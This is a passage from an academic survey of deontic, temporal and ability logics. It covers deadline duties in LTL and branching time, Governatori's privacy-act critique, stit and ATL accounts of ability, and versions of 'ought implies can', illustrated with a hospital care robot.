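| Several agents choosing independently | Built into the models | Needs an extension |

Dynamic logic can express that an action guarantees a result. For the corridor, the formula is [corridor]A ∧ ⟨corridor⟩A, where the second part ensures that the robot can take the corridor. If the robot has only a few actions, we can join such formulas with "or" to express that at least one action guarantees A. This becomes impractical with many actions, and impossible in a finite formula with infinitely many.

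The fourth row matters for judging conduct after the event. Meyer accepts that his logic cannot express that someone did not do what they ought to have done, only what would be true if they did it or did something else. Herzig and colleagues note that linear versions of PDL can describe what an agent actually does, and that some variants cover both actual and possible actions. Some versions of stit also narrow the gap with PDL by labelling choices with action types. A hospital could then ask both which action the robot performed and whether that action guaranteed the harm.

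## When is a duty with a deadline kept or broken?

The care robot's duty to get the medicine to the bedside by noon starts when the order comes in and runs until noon. To tell whether the robot kept this duty, we need to describe what happened at each point in between. Computer scientists usually do this with linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs.

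### One history at a time

LTL follows a single history, divided into steps. A trace records which atomic sentences are true at each step. The main operators are:

- X A ("next"): A is true at the next step.
- A U B ("until"): B is true now or at some later step, and A is true at every step before then.
- F A ("eventually"): A is true now or at some later step.
- G A ("always"): A is true now and at every later step.

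F no longer means "forbidden", as it did in Meyer's logic.

In standard LTL, traces go on forever. A version called LTLf uses finite traces, which suit a robot's shift. At the last step of a finite trace, X A is false for every A, because there is no next step. F A is false if the trace ends without A. With infinite traces, no initial stretch is enough to show that F A is false, because A might still come later. So without a deadline, an agent can put off a duty to do something "eventually" for as long as it likes, and at no step can we say it has broken the duty.

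### Three kinds of duty

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) defines a violation specification for each kind of duty, a formula that is true of a trace exactly when the agent breaks the duty. In the table, B is the trigger, A is what the duty requires and D is the deadline.

| Duty | What it requires after B | Violation specification |
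|---|---|---|
| Punctual | A at the same step as B | F(B ∧ ¬A) |
| Maintenance | A at every step until D | F(B ∧ (¬D U ¬A)) |
| Achievement | A at least once before D | F(B ∧ (¬A U D)) |

Each of these formulas is the negation of a description of compliance. An agent complies with a punctual duty when G(B → A) is true, and the negation of that formula is F(B ∧ ¬A).

Suppose an order for medicine comes in at 11:00. The robot must acknowledge it at once (punctual), keep its radio on until noon so that nurses can redirect it (maintenance), and get the medicine to the bedside before noon (achievement). Each trace has steps at 11:00, 11:30 and 12:00, except t5, which stops at 11:30.

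| Trace | Acknowledges the order | Radio on | Medicine at the bedside | Duty broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | 11:00 | 11:00, 11:30, 12:00 | 11:30, 12:00 | None |
| t2 | 11:30 | 11:00, 11:30, 12:00 | 11:30, 12:00 | Punctual |
| t3 | 11:00 | 11:00, 12:00 | 11:30, 12:00 | Maintenance |
| t4 | 11:00 | 11:00, 11:30, 12:00 | 12:00 | Achievement |
| t5 | 11:00 | 11:00, 11:30 | Never | None |

On t3, the radio is off at 11:30 and it is not yet noon at 11:00, so ¬D U ¬A is true when the order comes in. On t4, noon arrives at 12:00 and the medicine is not at the bedside at either earlier step, so ¬A U D is true at 11:00. The medicine is there at noon, but a delivery counts only if it happens before the deadline. If a delivery at exactly noon should count, the designer has to use the first step after noon as D. Under the maintenance formula, the duty still applies at the deadline itself, so a robot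 that switches off its radio exactly at noon breaks it.

Trace t5 contains no violation because it ends before noon. This seems right if someone stopped recording at 11:30, but less so if the robot switched itself off.

The trigger for an achievement duty should be a single event, such as "an order comes in". Suppose we replace it with "the patient's chart lists the medicine", which stays true all day. At noon the trigger is still true and the deadline has arrived, so ¬A U D is true at that step whatever happened earlier, and even t1 contains a violation.

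### What happens after the deadline

From the violation specification for t4, we can tell that the robot was late, but not whether it should still have brought the medicine. A late painkiller is usually still worth having, but a sedative is not once the operation has finished. Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007) classify deadlines partly by this difference in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*. They use a defeasible logic, in which one rule can override another, to distinguish permitted exceptions from violations.

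Their example of a duty that persists is a customer who must pay within 30 days of receiving an invoice. Three rules describe it:

1. When the invoice arrives, the customer acquires a duty to pay, with no end date.
2. If the customer pays while the duty is in force, the duty stops the next day.
3. If the duty is still in force on day 31, there is a violation.

A customer who receives the invoice on day 0 and pays on day 20 no longer has a duty from day 21 and commits no violation. A customer who never pays is in violation on day 31 and still has to pay. A further rule can add a fine.

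A wedding cake is different, because the guests have no use for it after the wedding. If a couple orders a cake on day 0 for a wedding on day 12, the baker's duty lasts only from day 0 to day 12. If no cake arrives, the baker violates the duty on day 12, and from day 13 the couple no longer has to pay.

The classification also covers maintenance duties, such as keeping a bank balance positive for 30 days, and permissions, such as being allowed to return a product for 30 days. Combining these options with persistence and sanctions gives 16 types, but Governatori and colleagues reject seven as senseless. For example, a maintenance duty cannot persist after its deadline, because the deadline is when the duty ends.

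The classification has no separate option for early performance, but whether it counts follows from the second rule. A payment ends the duty only if the duty is already in force. If a customer pays before the invoice arrives, the duty starts anyway and the customer is in violation on day 31. Most businesses would want another rule for this case. For the robot, whether early performance counts depends on what the duty requires. If the medicine must be at the bedside and a nurse left it there at 10:45, that requirement is still met when the order comes in at 11:00, and the duty ends at the next step. If the robot must hand over the medicine, the duty requires an event, and a handover at 10:45 would not count.

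Some deadlines involve no duty. Someone who wants to go to Rome must catch the last train at 22:05, but only because no other train will get them there. The robot's duty to deliver by noon creates a deadline of this kind. If the only route is the corridor, which takes 50 minutes, the robot must set off by 11:10. If it is still in the pharmacy at 11:30, it can no longer deliver on time, yet under the violation specification no violation occurs until noon. LTL formulas are evaluated on a single history, so they cannot express that the robot is late on every remaining history.

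### Deadlines in branching time

Broersen, Dignum and colleagues (2004), in *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines*, used a logic of branching time called CTL, whose formulas can refer to all the histories that continue from the present state. The same four researchers discuss how to define a deadline duty in a companion paper, *Meeting the Deadline*. Their simplest definition uses a violation constant, Viol, for each agent. An agent has a duty to secure a result before a deadline when this formula is true:

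¬E(¬done U (deadline ∧ ¬Viol))

E means "on at least one history", and "done" means that the agent sees to the result. So the agent has the duty if it is in violation on every history where the deadline arrives before it has seen to the result. In the example with five histories from 11:00, the robot has a duty to deliver by noon if Viol is true at noon on h3, where the robot is stuck in the lift, and on h4 and h5, where it stays on its charger. The nurse's delivery on h4 does not count, because the robot has to see to the result itself.

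Like Meyer's reduction, the definition derives duties from violations that the model already specifies, so it cannot explain why being late is a violation. It also has some odd consequences:

- If the deadline never comes, the agent has the duty automatically, but can never break it.
- If the deadline is now, the agent is already in violation, because seeing to something takes one step.
- If the agent will secure a result before the deadline on every history, it has a duty to do so.

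Dignum and colleagues regard the last of these as a serious defect. Under the definition, a robot that always beeps before noon would have a duty to do so. They suggest the definition fails because it requires a violation if the agent misses the deadline, but does not rule out a violation if the agent meets it.

The revised definition requires the deadline to arrive on every history, with no violation before it. If the agent secures the result in time, there must be no violation afterwards. Otherwise, the violation must start at the deadline and last forever.

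The revised definition removes some unwanted duties but not all of them. Suppose the robot beeps before noon on every history and never breaks any rule. Every condition in the definition is then met, so the robot still has a duty to beep. This may be harmless, since the robot will never break that duty, but it is not what people mean by a duty.

The revision also makes it more important to distinguish violations of different duties. If Viol covers everything the robot does wrong, a single history on which it breaks some other rule at 11:30 is enough to cancel its duty to deliver by noon. Dignum and colleagues consider giving each duty its own violation constant, as Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa did in 1994, but conflicts between duties can then go undetected. If someone has a duty to pay a conference fee and a later rule forbids paying it, two unrelated constants would not show that the rules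 conflict.

Broersen's *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL* later moved this approach to a logic that also expresses what agents can bring about, and applied it to both achievement and maintenance duties.

### A privacy law that LTL gets wrong

Even if we can write a formula for each kind of duty, it may not capture how legal rules work together. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that LTL may be unsuitable for representing real norms. He invents a Privacy Act, modelled on Australian law, with three sections:

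1. Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against having collected it.
3. Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

The Act treats personal and medical information as separate categories. A company with no court order collects both kinds, then destroys the personal information without looking at it. Section 2 excuses the company for collecting the personal information but doesn't give it permission to do so. Because the company never had that permission, it broke Section 3 by collecting medical information. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and they all agreed.

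He translates the Act into LTL using G for prohibitions, since a prohibition is a duty to keep something from happening. If "it is forbidden that A" is G ¬A, and permission is the absence of a prohibition, then "it is permitted that A" is ¬G ¬A, which is equivalent to F A.

A difficulty arises as soon as we try to describe a violation. "A is forbidden and A happens" becomes G ¬A ∧ A, which is a contradiction. Governatori avoids this with a new operator, ⊗. The formula A ⊗ B is true if A is always true, or if A fails at some step and B is true at that step or later. The Act then becomes:

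- N1: ¬order → (¬personal ⊗ destroyed)
- N2: order → F personal
- N3: G ¬personal → G ¬medical
- N4: F personal → F medical

Here "personal" and "medical" mean that the company collects that kind of information. Suppose there is never a court order, the company collects both kinds at step 1, and it destroys the personal information at step 2. We can check the formulas from the start of the trace:

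- N1 is true because the company makes up for its violation at step 2.
- N2 is true because there is no order.
- N3 is true because "personal" is true at step 1, so G ¬personal is false.
- N4 is true because the company collects both kinds of information.

They are also true at every later step, so the company counts as compliant under the translation. The mistake comes from using F for permission. F personal is true because the company will collect personal information, so the illegal act itself is treated as the permission that Section 3 requires.

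Governatori accepts that this shows only that one translation fails. He defends that translation as the natural one, and argues that a logic without permissions could not represent most legal rules. He also suspects that the problem affects any logic that counts something as permitted when it is true in at least one legal state. A state where the company has made up for its violation is legal in a sense, but that does not make the violation permitted.

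### Describing the violation instead of the norm

Many researchers now accept Governatori's conclusion but continue to use temporal logic. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) agree that no LTL formula faithfully represents an obligation. They point out that a formula can still describe the conditions under which an agent breaks an obligation, and cite 2018 work by Alechina, Dastani and Logan as an example.

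The Privacy Act shows how well this can work. Two violation specifications are enough:

- F(personal ∧ ¬order ∧ ¬F destroyed)
- F(medical ∧ ¬order)

On the company's trace, the formula about personal information is false because the company destroys that information at step 2. The formula about medical information is true because the company collects that information at step 1 without an order. These results match the lawyers' verdict.

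But we had to do some legal reasoning to write the second formula, because Section 3 does not mention court orders. We inferred that only a court order permits a company to collect personal information, and therefore medical information. The formulas do not record this inference. If legislators amended Section 1 to allow collection with a person's consent, Section 3 would automatically allow more, but somebody would have to notice this and rewrite both formulas.

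Governatori anticipated this kind of reply and objects that if we start from the lawful histories and construct formulas to fit them, people have already done the reasoning that the logic was supposed to do. This seems correct. He also objects that we would learn nothing from checking a system against such formulas, because the system would always pass. That would be true if we derived the formulas from the system's own behaviour, but we can derive them from the Act and then check a company whose behaviour we don't yet know.

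Violation specifications also handle contrary-to-duty obligations better than descriptions of compliance. Suppose a robot must not use the lift during a fire alarm, but if it does, it must announce that it is inside. Combining the two descriptions of compliance gives G ¬lift ∧ G(lift → announce). The second part adds nothing because the first implies it, and a robot that uses the lift makes the whole formula false whether or not it announces that it is inside. With separate violation specifications, F lift and F(lift ∧ ¬announce), a robot that uses the lift and announces it breaks only the first duty. A designer can then attach a separate penalty to each violation.

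Permissions need similar treatment. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026), Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler represent a permission only as an exception to a particular duty, with a formula that describes when the exception applies. This covers "no lift during an alarm, unless a firefighter says so", but if other rules refer to the permission, as in Section 3, the designer has to work out its effects by hand.

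### Checking a risk score and a loan system

Some researchers keep the deontic operators and add temporal ones. In *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, Priya and Rao (2025) combined LTL with the standard operators O and P. They applied the logic to data from COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and from a system that decides on loans. For each system, they translated the records and five requirements into formulas and used Z3, an automated solver, to check whether the formulas could be true together.

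| System | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | May assess people who have prior offences | Satisfied |
| COMPAS | Must assess people without using sensitive attributes | Not satisfied |
| COMPAS | Must not label people as reoffenders because of sensitive attributes | Not satisfied |
| COMPAS | Must not label people who have no prior offences | Not satisfied |
| COMPAS | People it labels may eventually appeal | Satisfied |
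| Loans | Must decide on every application | Satisfied |
| Loans | Must approve people who meet the financial criteria | Satisfied |
| Loans | Must treat similar applicants alike | Not satisfied |
| Loans | Must not base decisions on sensitive attributes | Not satisfied |
| Loans | Rejected applicants may eventually appeal | Satisfied |

Priya and Rao conclude that neither system is ethical by their standard. They add that the results illustrate a method rather than describe systems in use, and that they checked recorded decisions, not how the systems reached them. Other projects have since used similar ideas. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) turns duties and prohibitions over time into constraints on mental health research that uses financial data. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes ethical verification throughout an AI system's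 development.

Several of the formulas do not match the requirements in the table. Priya and Rao write the ban on labelling people because of race as ¬P(η → σ), where η is true of African-American defendants and σ is true of people the system labels as reoffenders. By their own definition of P, this is equivalent to O(η ∧ ¬σ), which requires every person in the data to be African-American and not labelled as a reoffender. No realistic set of records could meet this requirement, however fair the system. The COMPAS rule about prior offences and the loan rule about sensitive attributes have the same form.

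Some of the passes are equally uninformative. The duty to decide on each application requires only that the system approve it or not approve it, so the system meets this duty whatever it does. For the loan data, Priya and Rao count a person as able to appeal exactly when the system rejected that person's application, so no rejected applicant could fail the test.

The temporal operators "always" and "eventually" also make no difference in these checks, because each person's attributes and result have the same values at every step. Even if the records changed over time, a right to appeal "eventually" would have no deadline, so no finite record of an infinite history could show that the system had denied it.

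In the most informative result, the solver found that the loan system made different decisions for some applicants with similar credit scores and incomes. Priya and Rao describe this as a gender disparity, but the formula the solver checked does not mention gender. To test for one, they could require the same decision for any two applicants who differ only in gender.

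## What does it take to be able to do something?

We need an operator for "can" to express that the care robot has waited too long to deliver the medicine by noon. Kenny (1976), in *Human abilities and dynamic modalities*, argued that the "can" of ability is not a possibility operator like ◇. With ◇, "the robot can deliver the medicine" would mean that it does so on at least one history that is still open.

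### Lucky throws and face-down cards

Kenny read ◇A as "I can bring it about that A" and attacked two principles:

- A → ◇A: if A is true, I can bring it about that A.
- ◇(A ∨ B) → (◇A ∨ ◇B): if I can bring it about that A or B, then I can bring it about that A, or I can bring it about that B.

Kenny's counterexample to A → ◇A is a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime but is not able to hit it. Mandelkern (2024), in *The existential theory and Kenny's challenges*, quotes some of Kenny's other examples. Kenny could never remember how to spell "seize", so he guessed, and got it right half the time. Pope Pius XII gave speeches in English that he had learned by heart, but he could not speak English in the normal sense. Kenny accepted that one success can be enough to show ability if the task is too hard for luck to explain the success, such as pushing a wheelbarrow along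 a tightrope across Niagara Falls.

Kenny used a pack of cards to argue against the principle that if someone can bring about "A or B", then they can bring about A or they can bring about B. He could pick out, on request, a card that was either red or black, since every card is one or the other. But he could not pick out a red card on request, nor a black one.

The darts example alone does not rule out treating ability as a possibility operator, because A → ◇A holds only if every world counts as possible relative to itself, and we can drop that assumption. The card example is a stronger objection. If A ∨ B is true in some possible world, then A or B is true in that world, so ◇(A ∨ B) → (◇A ∨ ◇B) holds whichever worlds we count as possible. Kenny suggested separating possibility from action and writing "I can bring it about that A" as ◇DA, where D means "I bring it about that".

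### Some option, all of its outcomes

Mark Brown worked out a reply in *On the logic of ability* (1988). Bentzen explains in *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types* (2009) that Brown's models represent each action as a set of worlds, which are the action's possible outcomes. An agent can bring it about that A if there is some action whose possible outcomes all make A true.

The stit formula ◇[α cstit: A], which expresses causal ability, has the same structure, with agent α's choices as the options. It is true when at least one of those choices guarantees A.

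Suppose Alice stands in front of a machine that deals one card at random when she presses a button. R is "Alice gets a red card" and B is "Alice gets a black card".

| History | Alice | R | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | presses | true | false |
| c2 | presses | false | true |
| c3 | waits | false | false |

Her choices are {c1, c2} and {c3}. R ∨ B is true throughout {c1, c2}, so ◇[Alice cstit: R ∨ B] is true. But R is false on c2 and c3, so neither choice guarantees R, and neither guarantees B. The principle about "or" therefore fails. So does A → ◇[α cstit: A], because on c1 Alice gets a red card that she could not have guaranteed. However, if Alice sees to it that A, then she can see to it that A. Herzig and colleagues call this weaker principle "do implies can", and it holds in all the logics they survey that cover both actual and potential action.

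The machine makes the example simpler than Kenny's, because in an ordinary pack lying face down, the order of the cards is already settled. If there are only two cards and the left one is red, taking the left card guarantees a red card. Alice therefore has the causal ability to draw a red card, although she doesn't know which card to take. Kenny's phrase "on request" suggests he had in mind something closer to epistemic ability, which also requires the agent to know which action will work.

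In another of Kenny's examples, the President of the United States has the power to destroy Moscow, but not the power to bring it about that Moscow is either destroyed or not destroyed. ◇[α cstit: A ∨ ¬A] is true of every agent because A ∨ ¬A is a tautology, so ◇[α cstit: A] gets this case wrong. Using ◇[α dstit: A] instead fixes this, since nobody deliberatively sees to something already settled.

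### Strategies and groups

Kenny also rejected ◇◇A → ◇A. Someone can become able to speak German by taking courses for three years, but should not tell an employer that they can speak it already. Stit cannot represent this case without temporal operators, because what an agent can guarantee at a moment is settled at that moment. "α can see to it that α can see to it that A" is therefore equivalent to "α can see to it that A".

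Two logics from around 2000 describe what agents can bring about over time and in groups. Marc Pauly developed coalition logic, and Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman developed alternating-time temporal logic (ATL). In both, all agents move at the same time, and their moves together determine the next state. The coalition logic formula [C]A means that the members of group C have a joint move that makes A true at the next state, whatever the other agents do.

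ATL replaces single moves with strategies, which specify an agent's move after every finite sequence of states. Its key operator, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, goes in front of a temporal operator:

- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X A: C can make A true at the next state. This is equivalent to [C]A.
- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F A: C can make sure that A is true now or at some later state.
- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G A: C can keep A true forever.

In each case, the members of C must have strategies that produce the result on every history that is compatible with those strategies.

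Suppose a cupboard for controlled drugs has two locks, too far apart for one agent to reach both. The robot r has one key and the nurse n has the other, and the cupboard opens only if they turn their keys at the same step. Let U be "the cupboard is open".

| | The nurse turns her key | The nurse waits |
|---|---|---|
| The robot turns its key | open | shut |
| The robot waits | shut | shut |

⟨⟨r⟩⟩X U is false because the nurse might wait, and ⟨⟨n⟩⟩X U is false because the robot might. Together they can open the cupboard, so ⟨⟨r, n⟩⟩X U is true. Neither could open it alone even with more time. For example, ⟨⟨r⟩⟩F U is false because the nurse might never turn her key. But each can keep the cupboard shut by never turning a key, so ⟨⟨r⟩⟩G ¬U and ⟨⟨n⟩⟩G ¬U are both true, which is presumably why a hospital would install two locks.

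The student of German, s, may be able to do something in two steps but not in one, so ⟨⟨s⟩⟩X ⟨⟨s⟩⟩X A does not imply ⟨⟨s⟩⟩X A. But ⟨⟨s⟩⟩F ⟨⟨s⟩⟩F A does imply ⟨⟨s⟩⟩F A, because the student can follow one strategy until they gain the ability and then switch to one that achieves A. Kenny's principle therefore fails for what the student can do in one step but holds for what they can do eventually.

Unlike stit, neither logic can express what agents actually do. They also differ from stit in how they treat chance. Because the agents' moves together determine the next state, we have to represent Alice's card machine as another player, which "chooses" red or black. ⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩X R is then false because the machine might choose black, just as the nurse might choose to wait. ATL doesn't distinguish a machine that deals black half the time from one that deals it once in a million deals.

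### General and specific ability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) compares two trained tennis players. One is standing at the service line with a racquet and a ball, so she has both the general ability to serve and the specific ability to serve now. The other is miles from any court without a racquet, so she has only the general ability. ◇[α cstit: A] and the ATL formulas express specific ability, since their truth depends on the options available at a particular moment or state.

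Some of Kenny's examples seem to mix general ability with the ability to do something on a particular occasion. Hitting the bull once doesn't prove that a darts player can generally hit it. It is harder to say whether the player was able to hit it on that throw.

Philosophers disagree about whether general or specific ability is more basic. On one view, a specific ability is a general ability plus an opportunity. On another, a general ability consists of having the specific ability in a suitable range of circumstances. When that range is narrow, the general ability is fragile, as with a robot that can deliver medicine only when the corridors are empty.

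### What would happen if she tried?

A traditional alternative to Kenny's and Brown's approaches defines ability by trying: someone can do a thing if she would do it if she tried. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, discuss several counterexamples:

- Larry has such a phobia of red sweets that he cannot take one. But if he tried to take one, he would succeed, since he would try only if he did not have the phobia.
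- David can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but not by trying to, because concentrating on his breathing would make it abnormal.
- A skilled golfer is able to make an easy shot, but tries and misses because of a gust of wind.

They therefore separate what the agent tries to do from what she is able to do. On their account, an agent can do something if there is some "practically available" action such that she would do that thing if she tried to perform the action. David can breathe normally because he would do so if he tried, for example, to work on a paper. The golfer was able to make the shot because he would have made it by aiming further to the right.

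Roughly, an action is practically available if the agent could reasonably decide on it as a way of reaching the goal. This usually depends on what she knows. Suppose that one of a hundred buttons in a falling plane turns on the autopilot, and Lizzie doesn't know which. She can press any button, but if the crew ask whether anyone can turn on the autopilot, she should not say she can. An onlooker who knows the right button could still say, "She can; she just has to press number seven." Mandelkern and colleagues allow both readings, depending on whether we describe the situation using only what Lizzie knows or using all the facts. The *Encyclopedia* objects that the account is incomplete, because "practically available" is itself close to a notion of ability and the account does not reduce it to anything else.

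Like Brown's semantics, the account starts with a suitable option, but it covers only what would happen if the agent tried that option, not everything that might happen. As a result, Kenny's principle about "or" holds for specific abilities on this account. If Alice would get a red or black card by pressing the button, then she would get a red one or she would get a black one. Mandelkern and colleagues reply that "she can draw a red card or she can draw a black card" is true, even though there may be no fact about which half is true. They reject the principle for general abilities. Alice can draw a red or black card in enough normal situations, but there may not be enough in which she can draw a red one.

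They also object to Brown's account because of sentences like "Ginger cannot but eat another biscuit", which seems to mean that she will eat one whatever she tries to do. If "can" means having an option that guarantees the result, the sentence means only that she has no option that guarantees *not* eating one. Suppose someone forces Alice to press the button. She then has no option that guarantees not getting a red card, but it is false that she cannot but get one. This is good evidence that ordinary "can" does not mean ◇[α cstit: A], but it is not an objection to using the formula to express that an agent can guarantee something.

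### Does success entail ability?

In *Does Success Entail Ability?*, Boylan gives arguments for and against the view that doing something entails being able to do it. If a bad player hits the bull by luck, we have to admit afterwards that he was able to hit it on that throw. It also sounds absurd to say "I can't hit the bull on this throw, but I might." In stit, however, the corresponding claim that Alice cannot see to it that she gets a red card, but might get one, is consistent.

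On the other side, Boylan imagines a darts player who always hits the board but often hits the bottom half when aiming for the top, and the top half when aiming for the bottom. Before a throw, he knows that he will hit one half or the other. If success entailed ability, then either he can hit the top or he can hit the bottom, and neither seems true. If we divided the board into a million tiny regions, the same reasoning would imply that he can hit some particular one of them, which is implausible.

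In *Abilities and Success*, Boylan (2019) proposes that ability depends on what an action settles. Suppose a player is about to throw a dart, and no available action settles whether it will hit the top half of the board. Then "I can hit the top half" is neither true nor false before the throw. If the dart hits the top half, it is then true that the player was able to hit it, because the past is settled. "I can't" is true only if every available action settles that the player will miss, which is why "I can't, but I will" sounds absurd.

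Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, uses probabilities to argue that success entails specific ability. Ginger makes 10% of her free throws, and there is a 20% chance that her coach will choose her to take the next one. The chance that she will make it is therefore 2%. But if the coach asks how likely it is that Ginger *can* make a free throw right now, the natural answer is 10%. If ability required control, the answer should be zero, since we know she doesn't have enough control to be sure of scoring. The probability of ◇[α cstit: A] would also be zero, since the formula is false on every history if no choice guarantees that she scores.

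This evidence comes from Mandelkern's own intuitions and some informal polling, but the 10% answer seems right. It also creates a difficulty for the trying-based account. Suppose Ann may draw from either of two full packs without looking. If her available actions are drawing from the first pack and drawing from the second, the chance that at least one would produce a club is 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16 = 7/16. Yet nobody seems to think the chance that she can draw a club is 7/16. Mandelkern suggests that the trouble may lie in how we reason about conditionals rather than in the account of ability.

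A less divisive explanation is that "able" has more than one sense. *Ability and Possibility* argues that accidental success is enough for ability in one sense but not in a stronger sense, which is central in normative contexts. If so, Mandelkern may be right about much of what people say, but a theory of duty still needs the stronger sense, since we would not usually give someone the job of hitting the bullseye just because they have a small chance of hitting it.

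### A guarantee or a good chance?

The stronger notion need not be a guarantee. On a view that the *Encyclopedia* attributes to Jaster, we look at the relevant possible situations where an agent intends to do something, and she is able to do it if she succeeds in enough of them. The accounts differ even on the simple question of whether Alice can get a red card from the machine:

| Account | Before she presses | After she gets a red card |
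|---|---|---|
| ◇[α cstit: A] | She can't | She couldn't |
| Boylan | Neither true nor false | She could |
| Mandelkern | There is a 50% chance that she can | She could |
| Success at least 90% of the time | She can't | She couldn't |

For machines, the difference between a guarantee and a good chance is hard to avoid. *Ability, control, and chance* asks whether a machine that automatically fires a dart every minute has the ability to hit the bullseye on its next throw. Mandelkern discusses a lift with a 70% chance of carrying a 3,000-pound load and a 30% chance of snapping its cable. He puts the chance that it is able to carry the load at 70%. An engineer would more likely conclude that it is not able to carry the load, because nobody should rely on it.

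Requiring a guarantee, on the other hand, is too strict. In the original example, the care robot could guarantee delivery by taking the corridor, but only because the model left out wet floors and failing motors. Suppose we add a one-in-a-thousand chance that something blocks the corridor. No choice now guarantees delivery, so ◇[r cstit: A] is false, just as it would be if the robot had no wheels. If duties require ability in this sense, a realistic model would leave the robot with almost no duties.

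We could instead say that an agent is able to secure A with reliability p if it has some policy that makes A true with probability at least p. In a Markov decision process, we can check this by finding the highest probability of A that any policy achieves and comparing it with p. Both of Kenny's objections still hold. If p is 0.9, Alice is able to get a card that is red or black, but she isn't able to get a red card, even if she happens to draw one, and the same is true of a black card.

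Reliable abilities don't combine the way guarantees do. A choice that guarantees A and guarantees B guarantees both, but if it makes each true with probability 0.9, the probability of both may be as low as 0.8. A robot that completes each delivery with probability 0.9 has only about a 35% chance of completing ten in a row, if the deliveries are independent. Joining strategies end to end also preserves a guarantee, but not necessarily a level of reliability. If the robot can reach the pharmacy with probability 0.9, and can get from there to the ward with probability 0.9, it may reach the ward with a probability of only 0.81.

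Even achieving something with probability 1 is weaker than guaranteeing it. Suppose a robot's signal opens a door half the time, and the robot can keep trying. After ten attempts, the chance that the door has opened is 1,023 in 1,024, and if the robot never stops trying, the door opens with probability 1. But the tree still contains a history on which every attempt fails, so ⟨⟨r⟩⟩F(the door is open) is false. If the robot has a deadline, the number of attempts it has time for matters more than either result.

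The logic doesn't determine how high p should be. Mandelkern and colleagues suggest that a basketball player may count as able to make a difficult kind of shot by succeeding half the time, which would be far too low for delivering insulin. A threshold also leaves out part of what Kenny meant. Herzig and colleagues describe his notion as usually succeeding when one tries *under normal conditions*, and they wrote in 2018 that nobody had yet formalised it satisfactorily. A robot's test results mostly measure this general ability. If it completed 990 of 1,000 test deliveries in clear corridors, it can deliver medicine in this general sense, but it may be unable to deliver this dose by noon if the lift is out of order and a bed is blocking the corridor.

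## Does ought imply can?

Suppose the care robot receives an order at 11:00 to deliver medicine by noon, but the lift is out of order and a bed is blocking the corridor. The robot can deliver medicine in general, but it cannot deliver this dose. Most philosophers would say that the robot therefore has no duty to deliver it. They accept the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that an agent ought to do something only if it can. People usually credit the principle to Kant, and philosophers rely on it in arguments about free will and whether real moral dilemmas exist.

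Both "ought" and "can" are ambiguous. If a nurse has every reason to think a corridor is clear, then given what she knows, she ought to deliver the dose, even if the corridor is blocked and she can't get through. Cohen (2017), in *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, therefore applies the principle only to objective obligations, which depend on the facts whether or not the agent knows them. Cohen also specifies a time, so that if an agent ought to do something at time t, the agent can do it at t. The time matters because in many of the disputed cases an agent loses an ability after acquiring a duty.

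### Ten senses of "can"

*The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon 2020) formalises ten versions of the principle. Its duty operator corresponds to O(α) A, which means that α has a duty that A, whoever brings it about. Its models group worlds, which serve as histories, into moments and mark some worlds as ideal for each agent. O(α) A is true when A is true in all of α's ideal worlds.

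| Version | If O(α) A, then | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | ¬O(α) ¬A | α does not also have the opposite duty |
| Actual possibility | ◇A | A can still come true |
| Ability | ◇[α cstit: A] | α has a choice that guarantees A |
| Violability | ◇¬A | A can still fail |
| Refrainability | ◇[α cstit: ¬[α cstit: A]] | α can see to it that α does not see to it that A |
| Opportunity | ◇A ∧ ◇¬A | A can still go either way |
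| Ability and opportunity | ◇[α cstit: A] ∧ ◇A ∧ ◇¬A | α can guarantee A, and A can still fail |
| Control | ◇[α cstit: A] ∧ ◇[α cstit: ¬A] | α can guarantee A and can guarantee its opposite |
| Normative possibility | O(α) ◇A | α has a duty that A be possible |
| Normative ability | O(α) ◇[α cstit: A] | α has a duty that α be able to guarantee A |

Requiring only actual possibility rules out very few duties. An eclipse of the moon is possible, but nobody has a duty to bring one about. The ability version explains this, because nobody is able to cause an eclipse. However, it may be too strict for duties that other people can carry out. A head nurse may have a duty that a trainee's hands be clean, but none of the nurse's choices guarantees clean hands at that moment, because the trainee chooses independently.

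Control is stricter still. In the original example with five histories, the robot can guarantee that the medicine is at the bedside by noon by taking the corridor. It cannot guarantee that the medicine is not there, since a nurse might bring it while the robot sits on its charger. If duties required control, the mere possibility that a nurse might bring the medicine would mean the robot had no duty to get it there. Van Berkel and Lyon tentatively attribute this version to Michael Stocker and suggest that it may be too strong.

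They present refrainability as a stronger version of violability that requires the violation to be the agent's own doing. But the two formulas are equivalent. If A is false on some history, the choice containing that history does not guarantee A, so by the laws of cstit that choice guarantees that α does not see to it that A. Suppose a nurse has a duty that a window stay open, and the wind might shut it. The refrainability formula then holds for her even if someone has tied her to a chair. The same problem came up when we tried to define refraining with cstit. Replacing both cstit operators in the formula with dstit makes it equivalent to the version that requires ability and opportunity.

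The two normative versions allow a duty to remain in force when the agent cannot fulfil it, but imply that this ought not to happen. Van Berkel and Lyon connect both versions with Jaakko Hintikka, who took a more modest view of the principle.

### Which versions commit us to others

Some versions hold only in models that meet extra conditions on the ideal worlds:

- Normative possibility holds in every model.
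- Logical possibility requires each agent to have at least one ideal world.
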